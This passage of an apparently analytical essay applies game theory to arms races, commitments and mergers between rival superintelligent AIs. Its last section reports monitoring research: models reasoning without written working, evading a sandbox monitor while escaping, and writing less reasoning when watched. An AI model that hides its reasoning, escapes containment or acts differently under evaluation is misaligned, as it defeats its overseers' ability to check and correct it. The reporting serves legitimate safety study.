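Conditional promises can also fail when each depends on what the other side finally does. If A and B both promise to arm only if the other arms, they can keep their promises by both staying unarmed or by both arming, and the promises don't determine which. If A promises to do the same as B while B promises to do the opposite of A, they can't both keep their promises.

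*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues; working paper 2007, journal article 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other.

They solve the problem by making each side's commitment depend on the other side's commitment, not on its final action. A shop's advertisement must specify a price for every advertisement the other shop might place. In another of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. If the lawyers know each other's types and their fees are negligible, both spouses do best to hire flexible lawyers, and the divorce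 is amicable even though each spouse would have been aggressive without a lawyer.

The commitments are voluntary, so either side can decline to make one and play the original game. This matters for A and B because no authority could make them submit a program.

### Commitments don't choose the terms

Tennenholtz proves what game theorists call a folk theorem, as do Kalai and colleagues. Roughly, players who can make conditional commitments can sustain any possible outcome that gives each of them at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. The players all adopt the same program, which carries out the agreed plan and punishes anyone whose program is different.

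Conditional commitments make it possible for the rivals to avoid wasting resources on arms, but they leave a very wide choice of terms. Even if B did its worst and put all 100 of its units into arms, A could still get about 17 units of goods by putting 41 of its own units into arms. Any division of the 200 units that gives each side more than 17 can therefore be an equilibrium. For example, B's program could offer A only 20 units and put all of B's units into arms if A refuses. A would do best to accept, even though the two sides started with equal resources.

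A could write a program that makes the same demand of B. The two programs would then not match, and both sides would put everything into arms, leaving no goods. Conditional commitments can enforce an unarmed peace once A and B have agreed on its terms, but they can also make a failure to agree much worse. The 50-unit threat is safer because its worst outcome is the ordinary armed peace.

Kalai and colleagues describe the potential of conditional commitments as "essentially unlimited", and their theorem goes further than Tennenholtz's by letting the two sides rely on a lottery. Suppose two firms could enter a market that has room for only one. A firm that enters alone makes 10, two firms that enter together make 1 each, and a firm that stays out makes nothing. The firms would do best to let a fair lottery decide which one enters, which would earn each of them 5 on average. They can run the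 lottery without a third party if each submits a random number and the two numbers together determine the winner, because neither firm can then rig the result alone. Rivals who contest something indivisible, like the throne in Fearon's discussion, could settle the same way without arming.

### Revealing secrets only in return for a promise

The folk theorems of Tennenholtz and of Kalai and colleagues assume that both sides know everything relevant about each other. Real rivals have secrets, and one participant in the LessWrong exchange doubted that being able to make commitments would be enough to get them to share what they know. The participant suggested testing this with a formal model in which the two sides could agree on a procedure for revealing information before they bargained.

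*Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) develops a model along these lines. Its main example is a dispute over territory. Suppose A and B are contesting 100 units of land, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 units in a war. B has a 30 percent chance of winning if its army is weak and a 70 percent chance if it is strong. B knows which it is, but A thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that B is strong.

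A weak B would accept 20 units, and a strong B would insist on 60. If A offers 60, B always accepts and A keeps 40. If A offers 20, a weak B accepts and A keeps 80, but a strong B fights, and A can then expect 20 and B 60. Offering 20 gives A 62 on average, so A makes that offer and accepts the risk of war.

A strong B could try to prevent the war by letting A's inspectors see its army. Economists have found that when a side can prove such facts, everything often comes into the open, because silence suggests it has something to hide. But the inspectors would also discover the weak point in B's defences, which A knows only to be in one of two places. If A made a sneak attack on the right place, it would gain 5 units and B would lose 15. If it attacked the wrong one, A would lose 10, so it won't attack without knowing which is right. If the inspectors told A where to attack, B would end up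 with 45 units instead of the 60 it expects from war, so B refuses the inspection and the war goes ahead.

With conditional disclosure, B's program reveals its strength and its weak point only if A's program has already committed to a particular deal and to not exploiting the weak point. If B is strong, the deal could give B 70 units and A 30, so each gets 10 more than it could expect from fighting. If B is weak, it gets 20 as before. If A's program doesn't include both commitments, B reveals nothing and fights.

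DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that commitments of this kind can sustain every efficient outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure without a deal. The proof depends on the condition on disclosure. In an earlier model by Peters and Szentes, the programs revealed their secrets to everyone, so a side that had to punish a cheat could itself be exploited.

A similar promise would help with the inspection problem that Coe and Vaynman identified. In the earlier example, no deal was possible if the inspectors also learned about B's defences. If A could bind itself never to use that knowledge, it would accept as little as 80 of the 200 units, the same as without inspection. B would accept as little as 94, its expected payoff from cheating if A had an 80 percent chance of catching it and forcing an even fight. A deal would then be possible, with 26 units left to divide between them.

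The optimist in the LessWrong exchange had suggested much the same thing. If A claimed a hidden advantage but didn't want to waste it by explaining it, B could commit to giving A a larger share if an agreed procedure confirmed the claim. The sceptic's objection applies here too, because a deal that rewards a side for hidden strength gives it a reason to acquire some. DiGiovanni and Clifton's model doesn't include this incentive, because chance determines how strong each side is before the game begins.

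The model also assumes that neither side can fake what it reveals, and it is meant as an upper bound on how well very capable agents could cooperate. It does not establish whether real AIs could provide the proof it requires, or whether they could do so before they began to arm.

### What the power to arm is still worth

None of these sources calculates what rivals of unequal strength would get from an unarmed peace, but the earlier example in which A is twice as productive as B allows a rough estimate. When both sides armed, A got 62.1 units of goods and B got 87.9, because B, being less productive, gave up fewer goods for each unit of arms. Without arms they would make 300 units instead of 150. If each side gets its armed payoff as a fallback and they split the extra 150 equally, A gets about 137.1 units and B about 162.9.

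Conditional commitments could enforce this division if each program would return to the armed outcome when the other broke the agreement. Both sides would get roughly double what they had when armed. But A makes 200 of the 300 units and gives about 63 of them to B, which has no weapons, because B would otherwise build them.

Other divisions would also leave both sides better off than arming, and the programs could enforce any of them:

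| How they divide the 300 units | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Each keeps what it makes | 200 | 100 |
| Evenly | 150 | 150 |
| By splitting the savings equally | 137 | 163 |
| By the odds of winning after an arms race | 124 | 176 |

The last row is closest to Alexander's value handshake. It is the worst for A because it applies B's military advantage to all 300 units, including the 150 that exist only because nobody armed.

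If the power to arm affects the shares, it is worth having, even for a side that never uses it. In the earlier example, two equal rivals have 100 units of resources each. If B learns to make weapons that are twice as effective as A's, B would get 58.6 units of goods in an arms race and A would get 41.4. If they skip the race and split the savings equally, B gets 108.6 and A gets 91.4, instead of the 100 each they would get with equal weapons, so B gains 8.6 units from knowing how to make better weapons, even though it hasn't made any.

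The optimist was right that A and B needn't build arms to have their strength taken into account. But the sceptic's argument still applies to the research that comes before arming. If B has to spend 5 units learning how to make the better weapons, it still ends up with about 106 units to A's 89. A has the same incentive, and if both do the research, they are equals again with 95 units each. They waste 5 percent of their resources instead of half. To avoid that waste too, they would have to make their promises before the research began, or agree on terms that ignored it.

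## Why arming could return before superintelligent rivals merge

A promise not to arm can't recover resources already spent on arms. If A and B learn to read each other's code only after building 50 units of arms each, half of their resources are already gone. How much superintelligent rivals save therefore depends heavily on how early they can make binding promises, and on what they do before then if they expect a merger.

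### What a coming merger does to arming

In Alexander's value handshake, two AIs merge into a successor that weights each one's goals by its strength. Using this as a rule for dividing resources assumes that a weight of 60 percent brings 60 percent of the resources, which isn't always true. Suppose the successor maximizes 0.6 times the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the number of thumbtacks. If both take the same resources to make, it will make only paperclips, because each paperclip adds more to the total than a thumbtack does. If the value of each goal instead grows with the square root of the resources it gets, paperclips get 69 percent. Weights and shares match if value grows with the logarithm of resources, or if the two AIs write the shares into the successor directly.

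If they do match, the merger divides everything according to each side's odds of winning, and under that rule A and B arm as heavily as they would for a war. If they don't, the incentive to arm can be even stronger, as in the paperclips-only case, where the side with slightly more arms gets everything.

None of the works discussed so far calculates how the prospect of a merger changes arming, but we can by extending the running example. Suppose there are two periods that count equally (λ = 1), *m* is 0.5, and arms wear out after one period. Without a merger, each side buys 33.3 units of arms in each period, so together they give up 133.3 units of goods over the two periods.

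Now suppose A and B know they will merge at the end of the first period, and that their odds at that moment will fix their shares of both periods' goods. The successor won't need arms, so it will make 200 units in the second period. In the first period, the rivals are therefore competing for 400 − *G*<sub>A</sub> − *G*<sub>B</sub> units, and the first-order condition becomes

(0.5/4*G*) × (400 − 2*G*) = 1/2

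which gives *G* = 66.7. Each side spends in one period what it would otherwise have spent in two, so the merger saves nothing.

The same thing happens with three periods, when each side puts all 100 of its units into arms before the merger. With more than three periods, the rivals would like to put more units into arms but have none left, and merging becomes worthwhile.

| Number of periods | Total arms per side, no merger | Total arms per side, merger after period one | Goods each side gets, no merger | Goods each side gets, merger |
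|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 133 | 133 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 166.7 | 100 | 333 | 400 |
| 10 | 333.3 | 100 | 667 | 900 |

With *m* = 1, merging becomes worthwhile after two periods instead of three. If the periods continue forever but each counts for less than the one before, the turning point is λ = 2/3 when *m* = 0.5 and λ = 1/2 when *m* = 1.

Superintelligent AIs might well have a long future and care about it, so the bottom row is probably the most relevant. It is fairly favorable to the merger, since the rivals lose 10 percent of their resources instead of a third. But they lose so little only because they run out of resources to put into arms, and they would have more to put in if they had longer to prepare. Suppose arms last, and A and B have two periods to build them before merging. With ten periods at stake, each would put 200 units into arms and get 800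 units of goods. If they had agreed on an even split before building any arms, each would have got 1,000.

### Why rivals might not bind themselves in time

The simplest reply is that A and B should make their promises at the start. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) take this possibility seriously in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series of posts about conflict between AGIs (artificial general intelligences, or AIs about as broadly capable as people). Clifton's post in the series, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, suggests that AGIs could let rivals inspect copies of them, or build a common successor that acts on a treaty. The post then gives three reasons why they might fight anyway, all of which are also reasons why they might arm.

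One reason arming could return is competitive pressure early on. Two AIs that can't read each other may be able to design more readable successors, but if the work is slow and difficult, the one that starts it may fall critically behind. The potential gain is large enough that, in the running example with *m* = 1, each side could spend almost 50 of its 100 units on becoming readable and still do better than in an arms race. But this only works if both do it, and until they are readable, neither can be sure that the other is spending its units on readability.

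The abilities may also arrive in the wrong order. If early AGIs can start destructive conflicts before they can scrutinize a rival's inner workings or build a complete successor, Clifton thinks they may not be much better than humans at solving Fearon's two problems. Nobody knows the order, and developers could work on the peaceful abilities first, though Clifton isn't sure this would help. Perfect commitment and disclosure might end these conflicts, but a small improvement could make them worse, for example by making threats more credible and so more tempting.

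The last reason would apply even to mature superintelligences. A very complex AI civilization's willingness to fight may depend on so many things that a rival could only find out by running computationally demanding simulations of it. But the rival probably doesn't need to know. If a small program controls all of B's arms factories, A can check that program and ignore the rest of B's mind. Dai's merger has the same advantage, since each side has to understand only the new AI. The hard part is making sure the small program really controls all the factories.

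### When commitments clash

Clifton also points out that better commitment and disclosure don't stop two sides from binding themselves to incompatible demands. Suppose A uses a program that commits it to demanding 140 of the 200 units and building 50 units of arms if B refuses. B gets 60 if it commits to accepting, but if it uses the same program as A, each side ends up with 50.

This can happen even when both sides reason sensibly. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B's program will give in to a firm demand. Demanding 140 is then worth 104 on average, while offering an even split can't bring A more than 100. If B thinks the same about A, both make the demand. The programs can read each other perfectly well, but only after both sides have made their choices.

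Going first makes this even more tempting, because if B sees A's commitment before making its own, B's best choice is to accept 60. *The Commitment Races problem*, a forum post, argues more generally that agents who choose by expected results may want to commit as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can be disastrous. The post labels its claims "weakly held", but the running example shows why the worry is reasonable, since an AI that stops to study its rival may find that the rival has already committed.

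Rivals also have good reasons to make some deals early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit both sides only while they share the same uncertainty about the future. A and B might agree to an even split before either knows who will be better at making weapons. Once B learns that it is better, it will want more than half. This supports making joint promises early, whereas the danger in a commitment race comes from each side binding itself alone.

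#### Making a clash less costly

One proposed remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to both sides' plans that leaves neither worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) builds one from programs that can renegotiate. Each program has a default, such as demanding 140 units. The programs compute what would happen if both followed their defaults. If the result is wasteful, each lists the better outcomes it would accept. The programs then carry out an outcome that is on both lists, or follow their defaults if there is none.

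A might fear that its willingness to renegotiate would encourage B to hold out for more. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and colleagues have A list only outcomes that give B no more than a certain minimum, or no more than B was already getting if that is higher. B then gains nothing by holding out. They prove that each side does at least as well with such a program as without one, under some assumptions about what the two sides expect of each other. The main one is that neither side expects the other to punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

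The minimum is the least a side could get in any outcome that wastes nothing. If the only waste-free divisions between A and B run from 60–140 to 140–60, each side is sure of 60 units. That is slightly better than 50, and they could reach it by each building 40 units of arms instead of 50. If one of the possible divisions gives a side nothing, the minimum is zero and the guarantee is useless. The two sides may get more than the minimum, but DiGiovanni and colleagues show that they can't count on it.

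*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) starts from a related difficulty. Two sides that can sign any binding contract may still fail to agree on one because they disagree about what would happen without it. In the game of Chicken, if each driver expects the other to swerve, neither sees a coin toss to decide who swerves as an improvement.

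One solution is to let the sides play the same game for lower stakes. In a game of chicken, both drivers first promise to do something milder than what their two notes will imply, and then each writes down "dare" or "swerve". In one example, if both dare, each player loses 9 in the original game but only 2 in the new one, and no outcome is worse for either. The choices still compare with each other as they did before, so both players should choose as they would have in the original game. If the players can also make payments to each other, such improvements exist in many more games. If they can trade with an outside party as well, such improvements exist in almost every game that isn't a pure contest over a fixed total.

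Disagreement about what each side would get without a settlement is a much bigger problem after arming than before it. Suppose that before buying any arms, A and B each believe they would get everything in an arms race. If each would buy 50 units of arms, only 100 of their 200 units would be left as goods, so an even split of the 200 gives each side as much as it expects from the race. Now suppose they have already armed and a war would leave 80 of the remaining 100 units. If each believes it has more than a 62.5 percent chance of winning, each expects more than 50 units from fighting, and no division of the 100 can satisfy both.

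Safe Pareto improvements can greatly reduce the damage from a clash, but they don't necessarily reduce arming. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two parties who would have gone to war over a territory hold a lottery with the same odds instead. Each side's odds still depend on its arms. In the earlier fixed-prize example, dividing the prize by the odds instead of fighting doubled arming, so extra weapons would use up half of what the lottery saves. To keep that half too, the two sides would have to apply the improvement to the arms race itself.

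### Is the code that A inspects the code that B runs?

Program games assume that each side reads the program the other will actually run. But B could show A a peaceful program and run a different one.

Engineers already have a partial solution, called remote attestation. A program runs in a sealed-off part of a processor, which computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a procedure in which anyone with a copy of the program can compute the fingerprint independently, compare the two, and check the signature against a certificate from the maker of the hardware platform. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a design that also includes fingerprints of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which largely determine what it does.

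According to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), running the whole process inside the sealed area is still impractical for large models because it takes too much memory and slows them down. A small program that controls arms factories would be much easier to run there. It would also suit Tennenholtz's exact-copy programs, because the two sides need only matching fingerprints as proof.

But the signature is only as trustworthy as whoever holds the key. A and B have no neutral manufacturer, so each would worry that the other had tampered with the chips. Using two processors, one from each side, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, would help, as would building the successor together in a place that both can watch.

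A would probably worry more about chips that attestation doesn't cover, because attestation proves that a certain program ran on a certain chip, but not that B has no other chips.

A second copy of B could be running a hidden weapons factory somewhere A hasn't looked. Under the ratio form, even one hidden unit of arms would defeat an unarmed successor. With *m* = 1, the successor would need 19 units to limit that hidden unit's chance of winning to 5 percent, so some armed peace might survive the merger until the successor had searched everywhere. A thorough search before the merger would also show a rival where to attack, which is the drawback Coe and Vaynman describe.

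### Factories and research that could become weapons

A promise not to build weapons doesn't cover a tractor factory that could later make tanks. Such a factory still makes useful goods, so it is wasteful only if it was chosen over a more productive one.

Suppose A and B can each build specialized factories, which turn 100 units of resources into 100 units of goods, or convertible ones, which make only 90 but can switch to weapons at once. If their shares in a merger depend on how much convertible capacity each has, both will build only convertible factories. Together they then make 180 units instead of 200, and each gets 90. This is far better than an arms race, but both sides can still arm quickly, so a promise not to arm is safe only if each can respond as fast as the other can cheat.

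Research raises a similar problem. In the last section, weapons research had a fixed cost of 5 units. If the rivals can choose how much to spend on it, they may spend a lot more. Suppose the effectiveness of a side's weapons is proportional to its research spending, and *m* is 1 in the arms race that never happens. Doubling its research then raises a side's odds from 50 to 58.6 percent, and the usual calculation gives these results:

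| How the merger sets shares | Research spending by each side | Goods each side gets |
|---|---|---|
| By the odds in the arms race they skip | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| By what each would get from that race, plus half of the savings | 20 | 80 |
| Evenly, whatever the odds | 0 | 100 |

Rivals who never build a weapon could still lose between a fifth and a third of their resources to preparing to build one. It wouldn't help if research took fewer resources, because each side would do more of it.

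The best reply is that research has limits. If effectiveness grows only with the square root of spending, the 20 units in the second row fall to about 11. Two superintelligences might also both find the best designs that physics allows, and then neither would gain from more research. They could promise not to do the research, but that would be hard to check because, although an arsenal takes up space, an AI could perhaps design one just by thinking.

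### Other rivals

If two rivals merge while a third party remains, the arms their successor inherits might be useful against that party, so not all of the earlier spending would be wasted.

A third rival also changes who gains from a merger. Suppose C has 100 units of resources too, and *m* is 1. If all three stay separate, each puts 66.7 units into arms and gets 33.3 units of goods. If A and B merge, their successor has 200 units. By the paradox of power, the successor and C each put 75 units into arms and get 75 units of goods. That leaves 37.5 units for each of A's and B's goals, slightly more than before, while C gets more than twice as much as before.

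Each of the three would therefore like the other two to merge. They might all wait and keep arming. If all three merged without arming, each would get 100, so A and B could promise to merge only if C joins as well. C would then get 100 by joining and 33.3 by refusing. The promise has to be firm because, if C refuses, A and B would still gain a little by merging without it.

### How readable today's systems are

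Current AI systems are far from being able to verify each other's intentions, and in some respects they are becoming harder to interpret. Most of the evidence comes from monitoring, in which people or other AIs check what a system is doing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically use one advanced AI to watch another, reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it writes as it plans them.

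Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the institute's report of 2 December, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning would have nothing to read in such a case.

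In another test, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. This pre-release version, tested with its safeguards turned off, refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs.

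Models also notice when someone may be checking on them. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs. 凤凰网科技 reports an OpenAI finding that AI agents write much less reasoning when they know a monitor is watching. This is a serious problem for rivals because a model that behaves well under inspection may behave differently afterwards.

The trend may continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how OpenAI's training methods affect two rough indicators of monitorability, how well a model reasons without writing and how well it can control what it writes. Models better at predicting text reason better without writing, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) can give models more control over what they write. They conclude that models will become harder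 to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

These tests show how hard it is to read a system that nobody designed to be readable, even for a developer that has the weights and can run any test it likes. A rival would usually have less access. A fingerprint of the weights wouldn't solve this, because it identifies the model but doesn't predict what it will do. Superintelligences might still achieve mutual transparency by designing successors specifically to be readable.

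Monitoring works best when misconduct is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. In the sandbox tests, monitors caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. A large arsenal is probably easy to detect for the same reason, but a small hidden force or a new weapon design may not be.
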